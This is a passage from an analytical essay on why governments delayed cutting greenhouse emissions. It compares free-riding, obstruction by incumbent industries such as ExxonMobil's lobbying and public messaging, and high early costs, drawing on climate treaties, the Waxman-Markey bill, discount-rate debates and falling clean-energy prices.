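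Only Canada withdrew from Kyoto, and the countries that took full part in the first period all complied. Nordhaus therefore exaggerated when he said in a 2014 lecture that countries had dropped out one by one because "there were no penalties for dropping out" (IIASA, *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties*, 2014). Kyoto failed mainly because too few countries accepted limits and the limits were too easy to meet. This supports Barrett's theory that getting countries to join a demanding treaty is harder than getting members to comply.

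The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons and other chemicals that destroy ozone, had a stronger design than Kyoto. It barred members from trading these chemicals with non-members, and this threat worked so well that they never had to carry it out. Rich countries paid the compliance costs of poorer ones. The limits were permanent, whereas Kyoto's lasted five years, a short time for anyone planning a coal plant that will run for forty. The chemicals also trap heat, and Barrett cites an estimate that by 2007 Montreal had reduced greenhouse gas emissions four times as much as Kyoto was meant to. But ozone was an easier problem, because the benefit of a ban was so large relative to its cost that each industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. The treaty's design therefore explains only part of its success.

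Under the Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own pledge and faces no penalty for missing it. Nordhaus argued in *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (Foreign Affairs, 2020) that Kyoto and Paris share a flaw, because both rely on voluntary arrangements that encourage free-riding. A purely self-interested country would pledge only what it meant to do anyway. The agreement's regular reports may help, since some countries may do more if they see others acting. But the players in Milinski's experiment saw one another's payments after every round, and half of the groups still failed at the highest risk level.

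Consensus causes a different kind of delay. The members of the climate convention have never agreed on a voting rule, so a few determined states can weaken or block a joint decision. At COP30 in Belém in November 2025, for example, opponents kept a roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels out of the final decision. Majority voting would produce stronger texts sooner, but it would do much less to reduce emissions, because a vote cannot oblige a sovereign state to accept a limit it rejects.

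### Climate clubs and the European border charge

Nordhaus's remedy is a climate club whose members would all maintain a minimum carbon price, for example $25 per tonne of CO2, and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would not depend on how much carbon the goods' production emitted, because its purpose is to make countries join.

He illustrates this with the United States, assuming that all other high-income countries already belong. The figures are net gains in billions of dollars a year.

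| Tariff on non-members | United States joins | United States stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Without a tariff, the United States would spend $11.9 billion on abatement as a member and avoid $10.7 billion of climate damage. As an outsider, it would spend almost nothing and still avoid $7.3 billion of damage because of the members' abatement, so it would do better to stay out. A 4% tariff on outsiders would make joining the better choice. Much of the advantage of joining comes from tariffs that the United States would charge the remaining outsiders, and this part would disappear if everyone joined.

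Nordhaus then simulated 15 regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. No region joined without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25, a 3% tariff was enough to secure all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50, a 5% tariff secured nearly all of them. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff. If every region took part, these three prices would cut emissions by 18%, 36% and 72% respectively. So even in the model, the club worked well for moderate cuts but could not reach net zero with the technology of the time.

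The simulation also assumes that non-members do not retaliate. Nordhaus would change international trade law to forbid retaliation, but many of the countries the tariffs were meant to pressure would have to agree to the change. Barrett doubts that severe trade penalties would be credible or legitimate, and warns that they could start a trade war. That risk is a serious weakness, because the tariffs work only if outsiders accept them or give in.

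The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism is the existing policy closest to a climate club. Since January 2026, it has put a charge on the CO2 emitted in making certain imports, including steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser. The charge follows the price of permits in the Union's own carbon market, minus any carbon price the producer already paid abroad. Importers will not start paying the charge until 2027, so it is too early to measure its effect on emissions in other countries.

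Nordhaus found that charges based on the carbon in traded goods "do little to induce participation", because most emissions come from goods and electricity that countries use at home. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of its electricity, so such a charge would hardly affect its coal plants. A country that sends a tenth of its steel to Europe would pay only on that tenth, and might avoid much of the charge by sending its cleanest steel there. Barrett expects border taxes to stop factories from moving to countries without a carbon price, which would make it easier for a government to adopt one, but he thinks the free-rider problem would remain.

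The European charge does give other governments a direct reason to price carbon, since they can then collect money that their exporters would otherwise pay to the Union. Türkiye, which sells steel and cement to Europe, passed a climate law in 2025 that provides for a national carbon market. The timing fits the club idea, but Türkiye is also a candidate to join the Union, so it had other reasons to align its laws with European ones.

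## The view that incumbents blocked action

On this view, governments moved slowly because incumbents such as oil companies, coal regions and electricity utilities used their power to obstruct climate policy. A climate policy makes some people richer and others poorer, and those who would lose may be able to stop it even if the country as a whole would gain. Most models of free-riding leave out this conflict because they treat a country as one decision-maker.

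### Why a few losers can defeat many winners

Suppose a law would cost ten firms $100 million each and be worth $20 to each of 100 million people. The benefits come to $2 billion and the costs to $1 billion, so the law is worth passing. It would be worth up to $10 million to a firm to lower the law's chance of passing by 10 percentage points, but only $2 to a citizen to raise it by the same amount. The citizens could pool their money, but each would be tempted to let the others pay. The firms face the same temptation, but ten firms can easily see who has not paid, and they usually have a trade association already.

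*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2021) applies this reasoning to climate policy. It describes a contest between owners of climate-forcing assets and owners of climate-vulnerable assets. Climate-forcing assets, such as oil fields, cattle farms and car plants, lose value when governments restrict emissions. Climate-vulnerable assets, such as coastal homes and farms in dry areas, lose value when governments fail to do so. The paper counts workers' skills as assets too, so a coal miner who cannot easily find other work at the same pay has an interest much like the mine owner's.

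They also assume that people with more valuable assets have more political power. A policy that closes coal plants then leaves their owners with less money to fight the next policy. If the owners block the policy, they have time to build more plants, so delay can cause further delay. The same process can help climate policy if early measures weaken its opponents enough.

Because the climate responds slowly, the owners of climate-forcing assets get a head start over the owners of assets that warming threatens. A mine owner can see the threat from a climate bill as soon as a government publishes it, but the owner of a beach house may not notice the threat from warming for decades. Colgan and colleagues argue that from the 1980s to the mid-1990s, most owners of vulnerable assets did not know they had anything to lose, so environmental groups did most of the campaigning. Some of these owners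 have since organised. In 2017, investors holding $22 trillion in assets wrote to the G20 in support of the Paris Agreement. Other firms stand to gain from solar panels and batteries, but Green considers the owners of such green assets fewer and politically weaker than fossil fuel owners (*Existential Politics*, 2025).

Obstruction has a different motive from free-riding, though the two can look alike. A free-rider wants other countries to cut their emissions, whereas Saudi Arabia loses oil revenue when they do. Colgan and colleagues cite its efforts to undermine the IPCC's report on 1.5°C as an attempt to stop anyone from acting. A treaty with penalties could persuade a free-rider to cooperate, but a state that wants no one to cut emissions has a strong reason to prevent such a treaty.

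The theory is only a first approximation. Many investment funds own both kinds of asset, and Norway has relatively strong climate policies despite its oil wealth. Colgan and colleagues attribute these policies partly to Norwegian culture and partly to the country's practice of putting its oil income into a fund that can invest in anything.

### What oil companies knew and what they said

Oil companies heard about the problem early. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) report in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* that the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's largest US trade association, has known since at least the 1950s that people might be warming the planet. The historian Benjamin Franta found that the physicist Edward Teller warned an industry symposium about this in 1959, and that the institute's president told its members about the 1965 report to President Johnson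 within days of its publication. From the early 1990s, by Franta's account, the institute paid economists for studies that put a high cost on climate policies and left out the benefits.

Exxon, which merged with Mobil in 1999 to form ExxonMobil, did its own climate research. Supran and colleagues searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers and found 16 projections of global temperature, made between 1977 and 2003. Twelve came from models that company scientists had built or run, often with outside researchers. Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the warming that followed, then repeated the comparison after allowing for errors in projected CO2, since a good climate model can give a bad forecast if people burn more coal than expected.

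Between 63% and 83% of the projections were consistent with the observed warming, depending on the comparison. Projections with wide margins of error pass this test more easily. A stricter measure compares a projection's errors with those of a forecast of no warming. The company's projections scored 67% to 75% on average, meaning that their errors were roughly a quarter to a third as large as that forecast's. They projected an average of 0.20°C of warming per decade, much the same as academic and government models of the time. Company scientists also expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC first reported a discernible human influence in 1995.

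ExxonMobil expressed more doubt about climate change in its advertisements than in its scientific papers and internal documents. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) compared 187 documents, including scientific papers, internal memos and "advertorials", paid advertisements written like newspaper editorials. According to Skeptical Science, about 80% of the papers and internal documents acknowledged that climate change is real and human-caused, while about 80% of the advertorials in the *New York Times* expressed doubt. Supran and Oreskes also found 24 documents that discussed stranded assets, oil and gas reserves that would lose their value under strict climate policy. None of the advertorials mentioned this risk.

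ExxonMobil rejects the charge of deception. When journalists first reported on the internal documents in 2015, the company accused them of cherry-picking statements and invited the public to read everything. It later objected to the methods of Supran and Oreskes, in particular their treatment of Exxon and Mobil as one company. This was a fair point, because many of the advertorials came from Mobil before the merger, while the early internal research was Exxon's. Disagreement between those advertorials and that research does not show that either company contradicted itself.

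Supran and Oreskes (2020) largely met the objection with further documents in *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*. They found that Mobil had also followed mainstream climate science before the merger, that Exxon had also cast doubt on it in public, and that the merged company continued to do so.

The researchers are not neutral. Supran and Oreskes have advised on lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns urging investors to sell their shares in those companies. The Rockefeller Family Fund, a charitable foundation, helped pay for the 2023 study by Supran and colleagues. Deciding whether an advertisement expresses doubt also involves judgement. Comparing projections with temperatures leaves less room for bias, because anyone can repeat the comparison from the published graphs.

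The documents are good evidence of what the company knew and that it misled the public, but weak evidence of how much delay this caused. Governments could learn about the danger without Exxon's memos, because the Charney report had given them much the same estimate in 1979, and company scientists published some of their own work in journals. The campaigns probably delayed action mainly by making voters less certain and by giving reluctant politicians an excuse. Nobody has reliably measured that effect, and emissions continued to rise in countries where organised denial was much weaker than in the United States.

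### Lobbying and the Waxman-Markey bill

The effects of lobbying are easier to measure, because US law requires companies to report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. The sociologist Robert Brulle estimated from these reports that climate issues accounted for about 4% of all lobbying spending between 2000 and 2016, or more than $2 billion. *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds* (Gabbatiss, 2019) gives the sum in pounds, apparently by mistake. Fossil fuel, transport and utility companies spent far more than environmental groups and renewable energy firms.

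These totals do not show which side a company was on, because the reports need not state whether it supported or opposed a bill. *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (Leippold, Sautner and Yu, 2026) estimates this for US-listed firms from 2001 to 2025. It classifies lobbying as opposed to climate policy if the executives or lobbyists behind it donated mainly to Republicans, and as favourable if they donated mainly to Democrats. On this measure, firms that lobbied on climate spent an average of $267,000 a year against climate policy and $195,000 a year for it.

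Political donations are only a rough guide to a firm's position, because a Republican executive may well lobby for a wind-power subsidy. But the results broadly agreed with other ratings of the same firms, and with the reports whose wording revealed a position. They also fit the asset theory, since utilities that depended on coal and gas lobbied more against climate policy, while those that relied heavily on nuclear power lobbied more for it.

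Listed oil and gas firms together spent a surprisingly small amount on lobbying against climate policy, about $262 million over 25 years, or some $10 million a year. Colgan and colleagues cite a much higher figure of more than $200 million a year for the five largest private oil companies alone. The lower figure leaves out lobbying of state governments and in other countries, advertising, and most work by trade associations, which probably explains much of the difference. Firms may also spend little because they already have enough influence.

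The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated how lobbying affected the Waxman-Markey bill. The bill would have capped US emissions, reducing them to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020, and let firms trade permits. It passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but never came to a vote in the Senate. Firms spent over $700 million lobbying for and against it, about 14% of all lobbying spending at the time.

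Meng and Rode first had to identify which firms would lose from the bill without relying on what the firms said. While Congress was considering the bill, people could bet on whether it would become law, and the price of a bet reflected how likely they thought that was. The economists compared changes in this price with changes in each firm's share price. If a firm's shares fell by 0.5% relative to the market whenever the bill's chance rose by 10 points, for example, investors presumably expected the law to cost the firm about 5% of its value.

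They then compared each firm's expected gain or loss with its spending on lobbying. Firms with more at stake spent more, according to *The social cost of political lobbying around climate policy*, a summary from emLab, the research group Meng belongs to. But the relationship differed between expected winners and expected losers. Meng and Rode interpreted the difference using a model in which each firm lobbies to increase its own value, and concluded that the losers' lobbying was more effective.

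By this estimate, the bill would have had a 55% chance of passing without any lobbying. EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from an energy institute at the University of Chicago, reports that lobbying reduced this to 42%, even though the expected winners spent more in total than the losers. Earlier research had valued the climate damage that the law would have prevented at $467 billion, so the expected cost of the lobbying, in billions of dollars, was about:

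467 × 0.13 ≈ 60

Meng and Rode could not establish why the losers were more effective. They suggest that losers may organise better or know more about what a bill would do to them. The 13-point figure depends heavily on their model, because nobody can observe the same bill without lobbyists.

Even if the estimate is right, lobbying was only one of several causes. It accounted for 13 percentage points of the bill's 58% chance of failing, less than a quarter. Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy* lists other common explanations: the Democrats lost the Senate majority they needed to overcome a filibuster after Edward Kennedy died, President Obama gave priority to health care, and the Tea Party movement turned many Republicans against compromise. But the estimate covers only the bill's chance of passing. It leaves out any concessions that lobbyists had already won in the text and any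 effect of earlier campaigns on what voters believed.

Meng and Rode also found that a government could improve a bill's chances by giving free permits to the firms most likely to oppose it. This would reward some of the firms that caused the harm and leave less money for households. But it may cost less than waiting if opposition from a few firms can delay a law for decades.

### Obstruction and dependence

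A government may hesitate to close an industry even if nobody lobbies to keep it open. Colgan and colleagues give the example of Bełchatów, a Polish town whose power plants generate 20% of the country's electricity. The company that runs the mine and plants employs 8,000 people, and most of the other residents depend on it indirectly. Closure would threaten the town's livelihood and the country's power supply, and a minister would know this without hearing it from a lobbyist. Political scientists call this kind of influence structural power, as opposed to the power that firms exercise when they lobby, advertise or donate.

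Structural dependence on fossil fuels grows as people build infrastructure that uses them. A new coal plant adds to committed emissions. Its owner has a loan to repay, its workers need their jobs, and the local town collects taxes from it, so all of them have reason to oppose closing it while it can still run. Selling the plant doesn't help, because the buyer has the same interest. Researchers call this process carbon lock-in. It is political as well as physical, since the plant could close early if the people who depend on it had another source of income and electricity.

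Deliberate obstruction and structural dependence need different remedies. Stricter lobbying rules, or court cases against companies that deceived the public, could reduce obstruction. They would not help Bełchatów, which needs new employers and another source of electricity before a government can close the mine without doing serious harm. A government that treats all resistance as deception will probably neglect the people who depend on the mine, and they will vote against it.

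The distinction also makes the evidence harder to interpret. According to Colgan and colleagues, fossil fuel owners made little effort to oppose environmentalists before the mid-1990s because their economic importance protected them, although the owners did cast doubt on the science. Low spending on lobbying may therefore indicate great power, and a surge may mean that an industry feels threatened. But a theory is hard to disprove if both high and low spending count as evidence of power, so it needs independent support, such as the finding that utilities' positions depend on the fuels they use.

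Stoddard and colleagues give the broadest version of the argument. In their review, they used nine "lenses," arranged in three groups, to examine why three decades of climate policy had failed to reduce world emissions.

| Group | Lenses | How power causes delay |
|---|---|---|
| Davos | International climate governance; fossil fuel interests; geopolitics and the military | Powerful institutions set the limits of what governments consider |
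| Enabler | Economics and finance; models of emissions cuts; energy supply | Experts take the present economic system for granted |
| Ostrich and Phoenix | Inequity; high-carbon lifestyles; shared ideas of how people might live | Privilege, habit and lack of imagination protect the present arrangement |

Stoddard and colleagues conclude that power is the common factor. In their account, it includes the lobbying that kept any explicit mention of reducing fossil fuel use out of the Paris Agreement. Countries were still fighting over such language at COP30 in 2025. Power also includes less visible influences, such as the assumption in many climate policy models that people will remove huge amounts of CO2 from the air later this century, which gives governments a reason to postpone cuts. Some oil companies have replaced denial with net-zero targets that rely on this removal, while planning to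 sell gas for decades.

The general conclusion is less useful than some of these claims, because almost any cause of delay counts as "power" if the term covers a lobbyist's donation, an economist's assumption and a commuter's habit of driving. The review also did not test whether free-riding or high costs explained the delay better. It is more persuasive on energy supply, where Stoddard and colleagues point out that no commercial energy source had yet clearly peaked and then declined in favour of another. Oil was added to coal, and gas to both. Earlier energy transitions therefore rarely required an established industry to shrink worldwide, whereas climate policy requires several to shrink at once.

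### Firms in favour, consumers and world emissions

Some businesses have supported climate policy, so the simplest version of this view, in which business opposes it and the public supports it, is wrong. General Electric and the Pacific Gas and Electric Company were among the biggest spenders on lobbying over Waxman-Markey, and both stood to gain from it. Firms may also support a rule because it will hurt their competitors more, or back a mild measure to avoid a strict one, which is how Colgan and colleagues interpret Exxon's support for a modest carbon tax. These cases fit a theory based on assets, which predicts that firms will take the side that protects what they own and may switch sides when their assets change, as the makers of chlorofluorocarbons did. Counting all corporate lobbying as obstruction therefore exaggerates the resistance.

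Consumer demand for cheap energy is a more serious problem for the theory. Most people wanted cheap fuel and electricity, and politicians knew it. Voters in Washington State rejected a carbon tax in 2016, when oil companies spent little to oppose it, and a carbon fee in 2018, when opponents, mostly oil companies, spent over $30 million. The comparison is imperfect because the two proposals would have used the money differently, but it suggests that a carbon price can lose without a large industry campaign.

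Defenders of the view that incumbents blocked action can reply that people want warm rooms and a way to get to work, and past policy determined which fuels provide them. Airlines, for instance, usually pay no tax on jet fuel. Consumers also differ greatly in how much they emit, and Stoddard and colleagues cite research attributing as much as half of cumulative emissions since 1990 to the richest 10% of the world's people. But a government that wants to raise the price of petrol has to persuade everyone who drives. Consumer resistance was therefore partly an independent cause of delay, and it made the incumbents' campaigns easier to win.

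Influence on a bill is also very different from influence on world emissions. The United States emitted roughly 6 billion tonnes of fossil CO2 in 2005. If emissions would otherwise have stayed at that level and the law had met its target of a 17% cut, a 13-point reduction in its chance of passing would have added, on average, this many billion tonnes in 2020:

6 × 0.17 × 0.13 ≈ 0.13

World fossil emissions rose by 5.8 billion tonnes between 2005 and 2015, more than forty times as much. Even this estimate is probably too high for 2020. The pandemic and a shift from coal to gas brought US emissions that year to about a fifth below their 2005 level without the law. The law would have mattered more later, since its limit was to fall to 83% below the 2005 level by 2050.

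The failure of one bill can still have effects abroad. Meng points out that negotiators chose voluntary pledges for the Paris Agreement partly so that the United States could join without a domestic climate law. Resistance by incumbents in one country therefore weakened the treaty for nearly all the others. Part of that weakness came from the US Senate, though someone who looked only at the treaty might blame free-riding.

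This indirect influence does not explain the boom in Chinese coal use during the 2000s, when world emissions grew fastest. American oil companies had little say in how China generated its electricity. China's own coal and electricity companies, many of them state-owned, were powerful, but they gained much of their present wealth and influence from the boom. Incumbent influence therefore better explains why countries were slow to close old plants than why fast-growing countries built so many new ones.

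## The view that cutting emissions cost too much until recently

China built so many coal plants in the 2000s mainly because coal was the cheapest way to meet fast-growing demand for electricity. Cost may explain much of the delay elsewhere too. If so, part of the delay was reasonable, because a government that cares about its people's welfare may do best to start slowly when the alternatives to fossil fuels are expensive but getting cheaper.

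### The case for a gradual start

Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996) made the best-known argument for starting slowly in *Economic and Environmental Choices in the Stabilization of Atmospheric CO2 Concentrations*. Different emissions paths can lead to the same final CO2 concentration. In the paths the IPCC had published, emissions fell below their expected course almost at once. Wigley and colleagues drew paths to the same concentrations in which emissions followed their expected course at first and fell more steeply later.

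They argued that the later cuts would be cheaper. A power plant can run for 40 years, so it costs much less to replace plants as they wear out than to scrap them early. Technology would improve in the meantime. Money not spent on cuts now could also earn a return elsewhere and pay for larger cuts later. They still recommended doing research now and choosing cleaner plants whenever old ones retire, because cheap cuts later depend on both.

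The cost of cutting emissions also rises steeply with the size of the cut, because people can make the cheapest cuts first. Daniel, Litterman and Wagner (2019), in *Declining CO2 price paths*, derive a formula for this from engineering estimates by the consultancy McKinsey. Without further technological progress, cutting a share x of the world's greenhouse gas emissions costs about this fraction of world consumption:

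0.154 × x^3.4

With the technology of about 2010, cutting half of emissions would have cost an estimated 1.5% of consumption, and cutting all of them an estimated 15%. Large cuts would have cost more in 1990.

Nordhaus built similar reasoning into DICE, a model of the world economy and climate that he introduced in 1992 and that became the standard tool for such questions. DICE is used to compare the cost of emissions cuts with the damage they prevent, and the best policy by this measure is usually a carbon price that starts low and rises over time. In early versions, that policy slowed the growth of emissions without stopping it, so by that standard the rise in emissions after 1992 is not in itself a failure.

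However, even Nordhaus, the leading advocate of gradual action, wanted a carbon price from the start, and most countries had none. Some alternatives to fossil fuels were also affordable early on. France built nuclear plants to reduce its dependence on imported oil, and by 1990 they generated about three-quarters of its electricity.

### How the discount rate changes the answer

The case for starting slowly depends heavily on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists reduce the value of future costs and benefits. At a rate r, $1,000 of damage avoided in 50 years is worth this much today:

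1,000 / (1 + r)^50

Economists often build the rate from three numbers:

r = δ + η × g

Here δ is impatience, the extent to which people's welfare counts for less merely because it comes later. g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how much less an extra dollar is worth to someone richer. If people in 2076 are much richer than people today, a dollar of damage will hurt them less.

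The economist Nicholas Stern, who led the British government's 2006 review of climate economics, argued that people's welfare matters equally no matter when they are born. He set δ at only 0.1%, to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. With η at 1 and growth of 1.3%, his discount rate was 1.4%. Nordhaus wanted the rate to match the returns people earn on investments. In the 2007 version of DICE he set δ at 1.5% and η at 2, so growth of 2% gives a rate of 5.5%.

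| Discount rate | Value today of $1,000 of damage avoided in 50 years |
|---|---|
| 1.4% (Stern) | $499 |
| 3% | $228 |
| 5.5% (Nordhaus) | $69 |

Stern would spend up to $499 today to prevent this damage, about seven times as much as Nordhaus would. Stern concluded that strong action should begin at once. Nordhaus replied that this conclusion rested mainly on Stern's discount rate, and that using similar discounting in his DICE model raised the recommended carbon price about tenfold.

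Nordhaus is right to compare climate policy with other investments. If $69 invested at 5.5% grows to $1,000 in 50 years, spending $499 on climate policy seems to leave future people worse off than investing the same money for them. But this holds only if someone invests the money and later gives the proceeds to the people whom climate change has harmed. Governments that postponed emissions cuts set up no such fund. Average growth also does little to compensate people whose own incomes do not grow.

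Some economic models also made early action look less valuable because they used a much longer delay between emissions and warming than climate scientists find. The longer delay lowered the recommended carbon price and exaggerated the importance of the discount rate.

### Development first

Poorer countries had a separate argument against cutting emissions, which did not depend on how much anyone valued future benefits. In 1990 the United States emitted about 20 tonnes of fossil CO2 per person, and India less than one. Countries that were already rich had emitted most of the CO2 that people had added to the air. Article 4 of the 1992 climate convention recognises development and the eradication of poverty as the "first and overriding priorities" of developing countries, and the Kyoto Protocol accordingly set no emissions limits for them.

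In *On strategies for reducing greenhouse gas emissions* (2001), Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chairman, and Haroon Kheshgi of ExxonMobil examined the conflict between this claim and a stable climate. They calculated the world emissions that would stabilise CO2 at levels from 450 to 1,000 parts per million. They compared these with projected emissions from the developed and developing worlds if nobody took action, both in total and per person. They treated equity as a basic condition for international cooperation.

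The development argument is strong for India, where cheap coal power brought electric light and refrigeration to people who had neither. It weakens as a country grows richer and does not excuse rich countries. Fossil CO2 emissions per person are about 2 tonnes in India, 5 in the European Union and nearly 9 in China, calculated by dividing the national shares of 2026 emissions reported by CSIRO by population. China could fairly say in 1992 that its development came first, but that is a poor defence of the coal plants it is building now.

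### What waiting costs

Delay can cost money in two ways. If a government lets CO2 rise further, it accepts more damage. If it keeps the same target, it has to make larger cuts in less time. The 2014 White House report *The cost of delaying action to stem climate change* reviewed earlier studies of the second case and estimated that each decade of delay raises the cost of reaching a given target by about 40%.

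This is partly because costs rise steeply as cuts get larger, which makes starting late expensive, as well as starting suddenly. Suppose the world has twenty years to prevent ten years' worth of emissions. By the formula above, cutting emissions by half throughout costs 1.5% of consumption a year. Doing nothing for ten years and then cutting all emissions costs 15% a year in the second decade. Even if technology lowers costs by 3% a year and people discount future costs at 5.5% a year, waiting costs about three times as much.

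Daniel and colleagues used a model from finance to estimate the damage from emissions. DICE uses one number both for people's dislike of risk and for their willingness to wait, but investors demand high returns on risky shares even when interest rates are low, which suggests that the two differ. The new model separates them and treats emissions cuts partly as insurance against catastrophe. Its recommended carbon price starts high and later falls, as people learn how serious the damage will be and as technology makes cuts cheaper. The base case uses an interest rate of about 3.1%, so the argument for early action does not require Stern's very low rate.

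To measure the cost of delay, they set emissions cuts at zero for the first few years and used the model to find the best policy afterwards. They then calculated how much extra consumption people would need in each of those years to be as well off as if cuts had begun immediately.

| Delay | Extra consumption needed in each year of the delay | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 11% | $24 trillion |
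| 10 years | 23% | $100 trillion |
| 15 years | 36% | Not given |

Doubling the delay roughly quadruples the total cost, because people need more compensation each year and need it for twice as many years.

These estimates depend on pessimistic assumptions about catastrophe. In the base case, a world 3°C warmer has a 25% chance of crossing an irreversible tipping point within 30 years. At 6°C, crossing one is certain, an assumption the researchers call "at worst arbitrary". They also assume that the economy would otherwise keep growing at 1.5% a year, and that governments do nothing during the delay, which overstates the inaction of recent decades.

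In *The welfare cost of delayed climate policy*, a later paper still under review, largely the same group (Daniel, Litterman and colleagues) put the cost of a ten-year delay at about 4% of consumption a year, or $3.6 trillion. That percentage is less than a fifth of the earlier one. Two versions of a similar model gave such different results that neither figure is a reliable forecast, but both support starting early. In the newer model, cutting about 30% of emissions, roughly half the best amount, avoids about two-thirds of the loss from doing nothing. This requires a carbon price of about $63 a tonne in 2025, compared with $190 for the best policy.

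### Why clean technology became cheap

Clean energy technology has become cheaper far faster than most economists in the 1990s expected. The average cost of solar panels, wind power, heat pumps and batteries fell by nearly 80% between 2010 and 2022, according to an International Energy Agency report quoted by Common Dreams. The cost of solar power fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2024. Battery prices fell by a further 8% in 2025 to a record low, the Los Angeles Times reports in *Despite the setbacks, there was plenty of good climate news in 2025* (2025).

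Renewables are now the cheapest source of new electricity in most markets, according to International Renewable Energy Agency findings reported in Head Topics' *Renewables Surpass Coal as Global Electricity Demand Rises* (2026). In 2025 they generated nearly 34% of the world's electricity, ahead of coal (33%) for the first time in more than a century.

Solar panels became cheap because people bought them while they were still expensive. Their price has fallen by roughly 20% each time the total number ever made has doubled. At that rate, a 90% fall takes about ten doublings, so total production has to grow more than a thousandfold. A government that had covered its roofs with solar panels in 1995 would have paid many times the present price, but if every buyer had waited, the price would not have fallen as far.

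Governments paid for much of this early demand. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels in 1994. From 2000, Germany guaranteed solar panel owners a high price for their electricity for 20 years and passed the cost on to other electricity customers. Chinese manufacturers, with their own government's help, built huge factories to supply Germany and its neighbours, and prices collapsed. If every country had waited for cheap panels, far fewer factories would have opened and the panels would have stayed expensive for longer.

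The link between production and price does not prove that production lowered the price, because cheaper panels also attract more buyers. Nordhaus warned that economists who overlook this will overestimate the benefits of early purchases. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) estimates how much each cause contributed to the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012. Public and private research contributed most, but savings from larger factories became almost as important after 2001. Growing sales also paid for some of the private research.

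American weapons production during the Second World War provides a clearer test, because the government ordered the aircraft and ships it needed regardless of cost. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) attribute roughly half of the fall in costs to growing production and the rest to progress that would have happened anyway. If solar power is similar, delaying public purchases by ten years would have delayed cheap solar power by several years, though probably not the full ten.

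This seriously weakens the argument for waiting, since part of the progress governments were waiting for depended on their own spending, but it does not show that a rapid switch was affordable in 1990. Governments could have bought enough solar panels and wind turbines to bring prices down while leaving most coal plants running, at a small fraction of the cost of replacing them all. That policy would also have fit Wigley and colleagues' advice to invest in better technology before making deep cuts.

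### Clean energy and rising demand

Cheap clean technology now has a measurable effect on world emissions. CSIRO expects solar power, wind power and electric vehicles to avoid about 0.5 billion tonnes more CO2 in 2026 than in 2025. Since this offsets about two-thirds of the growth from rising demand, demand alone would have added about 0.75 billion tonnes:

0.5 / (2/3) = 0.75

If demand keeps growing at this pace, the yearly gain from clean technology must grow by half before fossil emissions level off, and by more before they fall. About half of the emissions avoided so far are in China, according to the Global Carbon Project, so the outcome depends heavily on China.

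Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025*, give a much larger figure, finding that clean electricity avoided 10.3 billion tonnes in 2025. That is the total for the year, whereas the 0.5 billion tonnes is the increase from one year to the next. They also found that emissions from electricity generation fell by 0.9% in 2025 while world emissions rose by 0.7%, so the growth came from other activities.

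Fossil emissions are likely to fall slightly in 2026, but the researchers who produced the two-thirds figure doubt that world emissions have peaked. "We can't say fossil CO2 emissions have peaked yet," Friedlingstein (2026) wrote when the results came out. Glen Peters told the Global Carbon Project that a one-year drop is a peak only if structural change drives it, and that the changes so far are not enough. Le Quéré was more hopeful, saying that faster growth in clean energy could bring world emissions into decline within a few years.

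Clean energy has also partly added to fossil energy rather than replacing it, much as oil and gas once added to coal. The United Nations reports that in the decade after the Paris Agreement, yearly electricity generation from renewables grew by 81% and from fossil fuels by 13%.

The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) estimates that clean electricity could eliminate around 60% of world emissions at little or no extra cost, mainly in power generation and road transport. The other 40% comes from aviation, shipping, industrial heat and agriculture, where many alternatives still cost more. High costs are therefore still a plausible reason for delay in cutting emissions from steel and aviation, but they no longer explain building a new coal plant where solar power and batteries can do the same job for less.

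## Which explanation fits the evidence best

All four explanations account for why emissions kept rising after the warnings, so choosing between them requires evidence that would be surprising if a particular one were right.

If people simply recognised the problem too slowly, emissions growth should have slowed as the science became firmer, but it did not. If free-riding is the cause, a small country should do almost nothing without a treaty that penalises outsiders, because it keeps almost none of the benefit of its own cuts, while a large country should do more. If incumbents are the obstacle, policy should depend on how powerful a country's fossil fuel industries are, and should change when their interests or the party in government change, even if nothing changes abroad. If cost matters most, emissions should fall first where the alternatives are cheapest, including in places whose politicians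 care little about the climate.

### The ozone treaty

Governments acted much faster on damage to the ozone layer than they have on CO2. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer filters out ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. In March 1985 countries adopted the Vienna Convention, which, like the climate convention seven years later, provided for research and cooperation but required no cuts. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 then committed industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and its members later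 agreed to phase them out completely.

World CFC production began a lasting fall in about 1988, so the response lag was about 14 years. For CO2, the lag is 38 years so far, even counting from 1988.

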